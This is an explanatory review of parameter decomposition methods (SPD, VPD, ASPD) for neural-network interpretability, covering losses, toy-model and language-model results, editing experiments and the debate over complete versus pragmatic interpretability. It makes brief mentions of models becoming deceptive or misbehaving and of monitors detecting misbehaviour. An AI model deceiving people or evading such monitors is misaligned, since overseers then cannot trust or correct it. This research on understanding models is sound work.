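*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced most of this. In SPD, each piece is a rank-one matrix that reads one direction and writes one direction within a single weight matrix. Unlike singular directions, the pieces need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Pieces that are always active together can then be grouped into a larger component.

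SPD also drops the fixed number k. For every piece, it trains a small network to predict the piece's causal importance g on each input, a value from 0 to 1 that measures how far the piece resists removal. Training then multiplies the piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the piece stays whole. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and the output should be the same whatever the value.

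In the small network, the importance of W's bottom row should be 1 on x and 0 on x′, where the score is 3 for every possible mask. If the predicted importance on x is wrongly 0, unit 2's activation varies between 0 and 3, and the score varies between 3 and 6. Training raises g to reduce these errors.

SPD has four losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD.
- The stochastic reconstruction loss is the distance between the original output and the output with random masks on every matrix.
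- A layerwise version masks one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal.
- The importance loss adds up gᵖ over all the pieces, for some positive power p, which pushes importance toward 0.

There is no simplicity loss, because the pieces are already limited to rank one.

The random masks also keep the importance predictions from performing computation that the pieces themselves should perform. Consider a matrix that copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged. A faithful split needs two rank-one pieces on almost every input. An unfaithful split could have many pieces pointing in different directions around a circle and switch on only the piece closest to the input. It would need only one piece at a time, but choosing that piece would perform much of the computation. Random masks partly restore the other pieces, so the output no longer matches the input.

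Bushnaq and colleagues tested this case by inserting such a copying matrix into the toy model of superposition. In the model with five inputs and two hidden numbers, SPD found five pieces for the first matrix and two for the copying matrix, although it had 20 available for each. The table compares the learned pieces with the true columns of the first matrix. A perfect result is 1 on both measures.

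| Toy model | APD: cosine similarity, relative length | SPD: cosine similarity, relative length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with copying matrix | Failed | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with copying matrix | Failed | 1.000, 1.031 |

On the compressed-computation model, the two methods disagreed about the MLP's output matrix. Both found 100 pieces in the input matrix, one per input. In the output matrix, APD had found 100 pieces, but SPD found 50 that were active together on every input, so they amount to one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that APD's answer came from a badly chosen k, which is plausible because SPD matched the original weights more closely. But they hadn't been sure in advance which answer was right, so the output matrix was not an independent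 test.

SPD also split the output matrix into about 100 pieces when the penalty on importance was too strong. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* later found that this splitting largely disappeared after a change that prevented negative masks.

SPD also handled a version with 51 neurons over three layers, whereas APD had struggled with more than two layers. The results for the multilayer models varied with the random starting point.

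Another problem arose with language models. Each importance predictor receives only its own piece's reading at one position, so it can't use context. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". The second "bank" probably matters more for understanding "manager", but separate predictors would have to give both occurrences the same importance.

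### Searching for the worst removal

A more serious problem is that random masks rarely produce the most damaging combination of removals. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded pieces each add 0.1 to the score and another 100 each subtract 0.1. With random masks, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.4. Removing only the 100 pieces that subtract raises it by 10. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that, in decompositions trained with random masks alone, some removals made the output worse than random.

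Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), appeared in May 2026. It searches for damaging masks by gradient ascent, changing the values of r in whatever direction increases the error. The pieces then train to withstand those masks. VPD has five losses:

- The adversarial reconstruction loss is the error under the most damaging masks the search has found.
- The stochastic reconstruction loss uses random masks on a random selection of matrices.
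- The importance loss again penalises pieces for being important on an input.
- The frequency loss adds a further penalty for pieces that are important on many inputs.
- The remainder loss is the mean squared size of the difference between W and the sum of the learned pieces.

VPD treats this remainder as one more piece, with an importance of 0, so the pieces always sum to exactly W. But the search can remove the remainder, so training discourages it from containing anything useful.

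An unlimited search would be too strict. In a network with superposition, idle computations still add a little noise to the output. The 200 small contributions above could be such noise, and a search that chose masks separately for each input could always keep the positive ones and remove the rest, which would make almost every piece look important. VPD therefore carries its values of r from one batch to the next and adjusts them by only three steps per batch. This favors removals that do damage across many texts, which indicate a systematic flaw in the decomposition, over removals that do damage on only one text and probably depend on noise. How robust a decomposition should be is still an open question.

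VPD also replaces SPD's separate importance predictors with a single transformer that reads activations from every layer and position. This solves the "bank" problem, but the predictor's eight layers contain about 400 million weights, while the language model that VPD decomposed has 67 million parameters. A predictor of that size could do a lot of computation through its choice of pieces, which makes the adversarial test more important.

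In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) adapted the approach to explain only a chosen set of inputs. Anything those inputs don't use goes into the remainder. On the compressed-computation model, they chose three of the 100 inputs and recovered exactly three pieces from the MLP's input matrix. This took about 500 training steps, while the full decomposition took 2,500.

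### Pieces that merge unrelated computations

A rank-one piece can still combine two computations. If one piece reads direction v and another reads direction w, and both write along u, their sum is

uvᵀ + uwᵀ = u(v + w)ᵀ,

which is also rank-one. The importance loss gives no reason to separate them when they are active on different inputs. A merged piece that is important at 500 of 1,000 positions costs the same as two pieces that are each important at 250.

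The researchers saw signs of such merging in some of their decompositions. Certain pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the read direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way. This helped to motivate VPD's frequency loss, which charges each piece

f × log₂(1 + n),

where n is the number of positions in the batch at which it is important and f is that number as a share of the batch. The merged piece costs 0.5 × log₂ 501 = 4.48. The two separate pieces cost 0.25 × log₂ 251 each, or 3.99 in total, so training now favours the split.

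The researchers acknowledge that frequency is only a rough stand-in for simplicity, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

### Whether networks have such pieces

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network consists of separable mechanisms, most of which are inactive on any given input. Toy models are built to have this property, but real networks may not have it. A reader of the *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* announcement objected that the most important computations might be active on a large share of tokens. For example, whatever makes a model deceptive could become active on many tokens after further training.

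One of the researchers replied that VPD can find frequently used pieces. In a language model, it captured attention to the previous token with two pieces, which are active on almost every token. The researcher said VPD should also be able to separate two common computations in theory, unless they are always active at the same time, but did not know whether it could do so in practice.

When two computations always occur together, no input can show that they are separate. The four requirements then don't determine the split, as with the two pieces of the copying matrix.

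Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, make a broader version of this objection. They argue that the weights alone don't determine which of many possible decompositions the model uses, and that training on the final output gives a weak signal in deep networks. Their method ties each piece to a feature in the activations. In their tests on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, VPD's pieces were no more interpretable than chance.

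Training may also leave out a mechanism that the network really has if another mechanism makes it redundant, because training favours short lists. Suppose the score is the larger of two contributions, both equal to 5. If we keep either one, the score stays at 5 however much of the other we remove, so the requirements allow us to call the other piece unneeded. Vigouroux and Sharkey raise this concern about their own method, where the missing mechanism could end up in the remainder, and note that full decompositions haven't solved it either.

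### The dispute over compressed computation

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) challenge one of the toy models used to test these methods. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced the model.

The dispute is about how 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions. The simplest strategy is to compute 50 functions perfectly and ignore the rest, which gives an average error of 0.0833 per input. The trained model did better, which suggested that its neurons were computing the functions jointly.

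Bhagat and colleagues trace the advantage to the route around the MLP. The model uses a random matrix to spread the inputs over a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, then uses the transpose of that matrix to read them back. This returns each input slightly mixed with the others. The MLP therefore has to learn

ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M corrects for the mixing. When they removed M from the training target, the model no longer beat the simple strategy on sparse inputs. When they made M larger, the error fell, up to a point. A model that had trained with M also lost its advantage as soon as they fine-tuned it without M.

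This is strong evidence that the advantage depends on M. How the model uses M is less clear. Its neurons mostly read and write along the 50 directions that matter most in M. Weights that Bhagat and colleagues constructed from M alone also beat the simple strategy, but they gave higher error and were less sparse than the trained model's weights.

Braun and colleagues had already suspected that this model's solution might depend less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. They chose the name "compressed computation" to avoid confusing the two.

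The learned pieces still match the model's weights after the reanalysis. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron connects each input to its output, and those measurements don't depend on why training produced the connections. But the result is now weaker evidence that parameter decomposition can separate more computations than a layer has neurons, since the model may not be doing 100 separate computations. The two- and three-layer versions use the same kind of residual route, so the same doubt applies to them. The toy model of superposition is unaffected, but it mainly tests whether a method can separate stored features.

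## What learned pieces reveal about language-model outputs

Researchers can check the pieces learned from a toy model against mechanisms they already know, but nobody knows the correct mechanisms in a language model trained on ordinary text. Researchers must instead judge the pieces by how well they reproduce the model, whether people can interpret them, and whether editing them has the expected effects. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies these tests to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on a large collection of text called the Pile.

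VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces and left the token embeddings whole. Only 9,972 pieces ended up in use, and on average 205 of them, about 2%, were important at any one token position. The SVD of the same matrices would give 18,432 singular directions. VPD could have used about twice that many pieces but used only about half that many. The query matrix in the second layer, for example, has 768 singular directions but only 15 pieces in use.

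### How well the pieces reproduce the model

If VPD has found the right pieces, the model should predict text nearly as well with only the important ones. The table gives the loss (the average error in predicting new text) under different masks. Every version of the model except the original leaves out the remainder.

| What stays in the weights | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
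| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every piece, scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column compares each version with the original model at an earlier point in its training. With only the pieces whose importance is above 0, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 11.8% of its training. Bushnaq, who co-wrote the paper, had supported this kind of measure in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) because a small rise in loss can undo most of a model's training. Bushnaq estimated that inserting a single sparse autoencoder into a language model usually made it no better than a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth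 of the compute.

VPD does well by this measure. It recovers 8–27% with every layer decomposed, while a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 10% when it replaced just one layer of GPT-4. The comparison is loose, though, because the percentage depends on how fast each model was still improving late in training. In the small model, the last 18% of training lowered the loss by only 0.01.

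Removing the other pieces outright raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so together they still improve the model's predictions somewhat.

A deliberate search for damaging removals does far more harm. The search changes only how much of each supposedly unneeded piece stays in place, and the table shows how far the model's predictions then diverge from the original's:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
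|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the predictions are much worse than random. The decomposition clearly fails the requirement that any combination of unneeded pieces be removable. The researchers don't want complete robustness, because a strong enough search can exploit harmless noise, but they think decompositions could be much more robust than this one. As a practical standard, they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals people are likely to make. They don't know whether this one is robust enough for explanations of different prompts to be combined correctly.

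### Comparisons with transcoders

The main alternative to VPD is to imitate the MLPs with transcoders. When all four MLPs were replaced at once, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This held under each of three ways of counting the parts.

That comparison favours VPD because VPD is trained to match the model's final output, whereas transcoders are normally trained to match the activations at each layer. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same objectives, VPD no longer performed better. It still did better when the test differed from the training objective, while the transcoders overfitted to the objective they were trained on.

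Transcoders tend to divide a broad feature into many narrow ones when given more capacity. VPD, by contrast, used about the same number of pieces whether it had half or four times the usual number available. The pieces themselves are less stable than their number. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when VPD ran twice from different random starting points, the best-matching pieces had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Some of this variation is harmless, because a mechanism that needs several rank-one pieces can be split into them in many ways, but the variation is a reason for caution about any one piece's description.

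To test interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a piece was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's pieces did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, as long as the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. This shows that pieces respond to coherent sets of texts. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network need not use a feature just because someone can describe it well.

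VPD's clearest advantage is that it also decomposes attention, including mechanisms spread over several heads. For example, one query piece responds to forms of "to be". It matches two key pieces, one for "it" and one mainly for "there", and together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is". Most of the match happens in one head and some in another. On "she is", the query piece still responds strongly, but it usually isn't important because no key matches it. The detector also makes mistakes, such as attending from "is" to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

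### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The researchers traced this prediction in three steps:

1. They pruned the pieces. Even a short prompt uses hundreds, so they kept the pieces fixed and learned new importances for this prompt alone. Training kept as few pieces as possible while requiring "her" to stay likely under random and adversarial removal of the rest.
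2. They measured how strongly each remaining piece influenced later ones:

   attribution = g × a × slope of the later piece's activation with respect to a,

   where a is the earlier piece's activation and g is its importance. They blocked the gradient through all other pieces, so the slope covers only the direct effect.
3. They started at the output and followed the largest attributions backward.

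The pruned graph has 150 pieces, and two routes through it supply the largest positive attributions to "her".

One route carries gender information from "princess" through two pieces in the first MLP. One of these pieces responds to women's names and words about women, but also to some scientific text. A value piece and an output piece in the last attention layer then carry the information to "lost". The query and key pieces on this route are active on almost every token, so the model seems to be using a general tendency to attend to the previous word. Removing the output piece from the full model makes "his" the top prediction, which is good evidence that the model relies on this route.

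The other route starts at the verb "lost". Pieces in the first MLP respond to it, and pieces in the third MLP then favour pronouns that can follow it.

When the researchers pruned again without random or adversarial removals, only six pieces remained, and these were nearly the same as the strongest pieces on the two routes. The table shows the probability of "her" with each set of pieces. In the full model, it is 0.586.

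| What happens to the other pieces | 150 pieces kept | 6 pieces kept |
|---|---|---|
| Removed completely | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Removed by random amounts | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Removed in the most damaging way found | 0.443 | Below 0.0005 |

The six pieces are enough on their own when everything else is removed, and they also produce "her" after "The lady lost". But they make "her" far more likely than the full model does, and they can't suppress computations that favour other words. The researchers therefore consider the larger graph more faithful.

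The larger graph isn't definitive either. The most damaging removal still lowers the probability to 0.443, so something is missing. The search may also have included some of the 150 pieces only because of noise.

For "The prince lost", the model predicts "his" with a probability of 0.512. The graph has 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess graph. Without adversarial removal, six pieces again remain. The ones that carry information from "prince" respond to both male and female contexts, though more often to male ones. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only these six, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns unless it detects a woman, but the evidence comes from a set that fails the adversarial test.

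### Closing a bracket

After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. The pruned graph has 158 pieces, most of which seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar marks. The two largest attributions come from output pieces in the third and fourth MLPs. Removing one of them from the full model lowers the probability to 0.243 or 0.158, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favours other marks, such as ")", so these pieces seem to select the type of bracket.

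Attention in the second and third layers carries information about "<" forward to "v". Removing the graph's second-layer attention output pieces from the full model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015. But if everything outside the graph has already been removed, removing the same pieces leaves the probability at almost 1. A search that always removes the other pieces completely could therefore discard attention pieces that the full model depends on. Pruning this way left only 14 pieces.

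### What an attribution graph leaves out

The researchers warn that an attribution graph records how strongly one piece influenced another on one prompt, but not the rule that connects them, so no one could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

The small network shows the difference. On x = (2, −1), a graph would show the first input adding 8 to unit 2, the second subtracting 5, and unit 2 subtracting 3 from the score. Suppose we use these numbers to predict the score on x′ = (1, −1). Halving the first input's effect makes unit 2 equal to 4 − 5 = −1, which would add 1 to the score. Unit 1 drops to 3, so the prediction is 3 + 1 = 4. The real score is 3 because ReLU turns −1 into 0, a step the graph doesn't include.

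Gradients can also understate the influence of a piece that acts through a saturated softmax, as they do in attribution patching. The researchers want to replace the graphs with an account of how pieces combine at each nonlinear step. Their preliminary measurements suggest that these combinations are simpler than they might have been.

### Editing one piece by hand

A piece that reads one direction and writes another should be easy to edit. The researchers chose a piece in the third MLP that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but responds little or not at all to other colons. They replaced its write direction with one that makes the token "o" more likely, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

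The edit worked, with some side effects. The researchers also changed the same matrix with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA balanced producing "o" and preserving other predictions better than the edit did, both near emoticons and in general text. With ten examples, LoRA did better than the edit near emoticons but worse in general text.

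The hand edit needed no training examples of its own, so this kind of edit might help where labelled data is scarce. But the researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable case, because the model had several pieces that dealt almost entirely with emoticons.

### Decomposing only part of a model's behaviour

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation, so other researchers have tried to recover only the pieces behind particular outputs. An early attempt, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, used SPD. In a two-layer attention model that had to find an earlier marker and copy the token after it, SPD found one piece in each of five matrices. The last value matrix had 11, probably because it has to convey which of 128 tokens to copy.

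The same paper decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Only 96 pieces were active. In the first MLP, two were active only on Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Removing their directions from GPT-2 made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on unrelated examples. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for golf's most famous athlete. The first MLP is much earlier than the middle layers that Meng and colleagues found with causal tracing, though a successful edit is weak evidence about where a model stores a fact.

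Training on two sentences also leaves most of each piece undetermined, because the piece can respond in any way to directions that those sentences never use. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on ordinary text at the same time. The pieces have to work on the chosen inputs even when an adversarial search removes the remainder, but the remainder stays in place on ordinary text.

This method was used to extract what the four-layer model needs for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. It produced 1,638 pieces with about 7% of the computation used for the full decomposition. With only these pieces, the model's predictions diverged from the original's by about 0.6 on CSS and by 2 or more on every other language tested. One piece responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it harmed only the CSS predictions.

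They also decomposed a 12-layer model on "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers normally complete with "np" and "pd", and found 248 pieces. Removing the pieces specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion and barely affected other text. When they fitted the pieces to the two prompts alone, the same kind of removal had heavy side effects.

In a harder test, they swapped the write directions of two pairs of these pieces. The edited model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and most of its other predictions barely changed. This is stronger evidence than removing pieces, because training had never optimised them for swapping. However, the two prompts were an easy case, since each requires only a short memorised completion.

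The list of pieces depends on the chosen inputs. In the four-layer model, the two import prompts gave 77 pieces, while the full decomposition marks 1,708 as active on the same prompts. One reason for the difference is that two pieces can merge if they are always active together on the chosen inputs.

A more serious problem is that the method can miss redundant mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with two attention layers, either of which could do the task alone, and the method missed many of the pieces involved. To check for such gaps elsewhere, they removed each piece from both the full model and the recovered circuit. If removing a piece clearly damages the circuit but has little effect on the full model, the rest of the model may contain a backup that the method missed. They saw no sign of this for the import prompts in the 12-layer model, but some for CSS. Someone who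 tries to erase a fact by removing the pieces the method finds could therefore leave a working copy behind.

### Tying pieces to activation features

Cao and colleagues wanted a stronger training signal than the final output gives. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains an encoder to detect sparse features in the residual stream, and each feature switches on its own piece. The active pieces have to reproduce the matrix's output, and the features have to reproduce the activations, so training one matrix doesn't depend on the layers after it.

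They compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. The first score in each cell is ASPD's and the second is VPD's:

| Test | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the odd text out (chance is 0.2) | 0.68, 0.37 | 0.62, 0.20 | 0.57, 0.22 |
| Overlap between pieces (lower is better) | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.44 | 0.03, 0.18 |
| Match between a piece's meaning and its effect (chance is 0) | 1.02, 0.31 | 0.30, −0.02 | 0.61, 0.17 |
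| Precision of edits, relative to random pieces (chance is 1) | 3.1, 0.9 | 2.7, 0.5 | 6.7, 0.9 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces scored close to chance on the odd-one-out test. Also training VPD to match the matrix's own output raised these scores only to 0.25 and 0.24. The VPD researchers have described their approach as more or less ready for larger models, and these results are a reason to doubt that. However, Cao and colleagues chose the settings themselves and tested only one matrix per model. A plain transcoder did as well as ASPD on the Qwen test (0.60) but much worse on the Gemma test (0.29).

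The scores also don't measure what VPD was designed for. ASPD doesn't require its pieces to add up to the original weights or to withstand adversarial removal, so the encoder could do part of the computation itself, as in the copying-matrix example. When Cao and colleagues added VPD's objectives, the effects on their measures were mixed or harmful. ASPD's pieces are easier to describe and edit, but that doesn't show that the original matrix uses them.

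Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and found known parts of the indirect-object circuit. Removing one query-key pair from S-inhibition head 8.6 suppressed most of the head's normal attention to the repeated name. Some pieces were too coarse, such as one that responded to any token after a name when the circuit needed one specific to the token after "John".

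### The dispute over complete accounts

Parameter decomposition aims eventually to explain everything a network does. Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from that goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

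Lindsey's reasons are partly practical. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have sometimes misbehaved. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

The VPD researchers give several reasons to continue this work. VPD splits the original weights into pieces, and any combination of those pieces is a network of the same design. Transcoders instead replace part of the network with something of a different form, so they can learn computations that the original doesn't perform. VPD's explanations of single prompts could also be combined into an account of the whole model. The researchers believe that people will need to understand algorithms in terms of parameters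 before they can design networks with the qualities they want. They expect later methods to resemble VPD, even if key parts of it need rethinking.

A reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends this kind of research on more general grounds. It argues that choosing work by its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their discoveries would lead to.

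The two sides partly want different things. A monitor can be useful if it detects a reliable sign of misbehaviour, even when nobody knows the full mechanism. Showing that a model lacks a particular kind of hidden mechanism requires a much more complete account, which current decompositions are far from providing. In the four-layer model, a single pronoun involved about 150 pieces, and the researchers traced only the strongest routes among them. The argument about merging explanations also depends on the current decomposition being robust, which it may not be.

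Complete accounts may be easier with ordinary neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, the company where much of the VPD work took place, argued that neurons in large models are already mostly interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Mowshowitz considers the work important but thinks some of the claims about it are overstated. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a related result from Goodfire, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9%.

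If these findings hold up, researchers could start from a model's existing neurons without first training a decomposition. They would still have to work out how those neurons combine to produce an output, which VPD's attribution graphs don't explain either.
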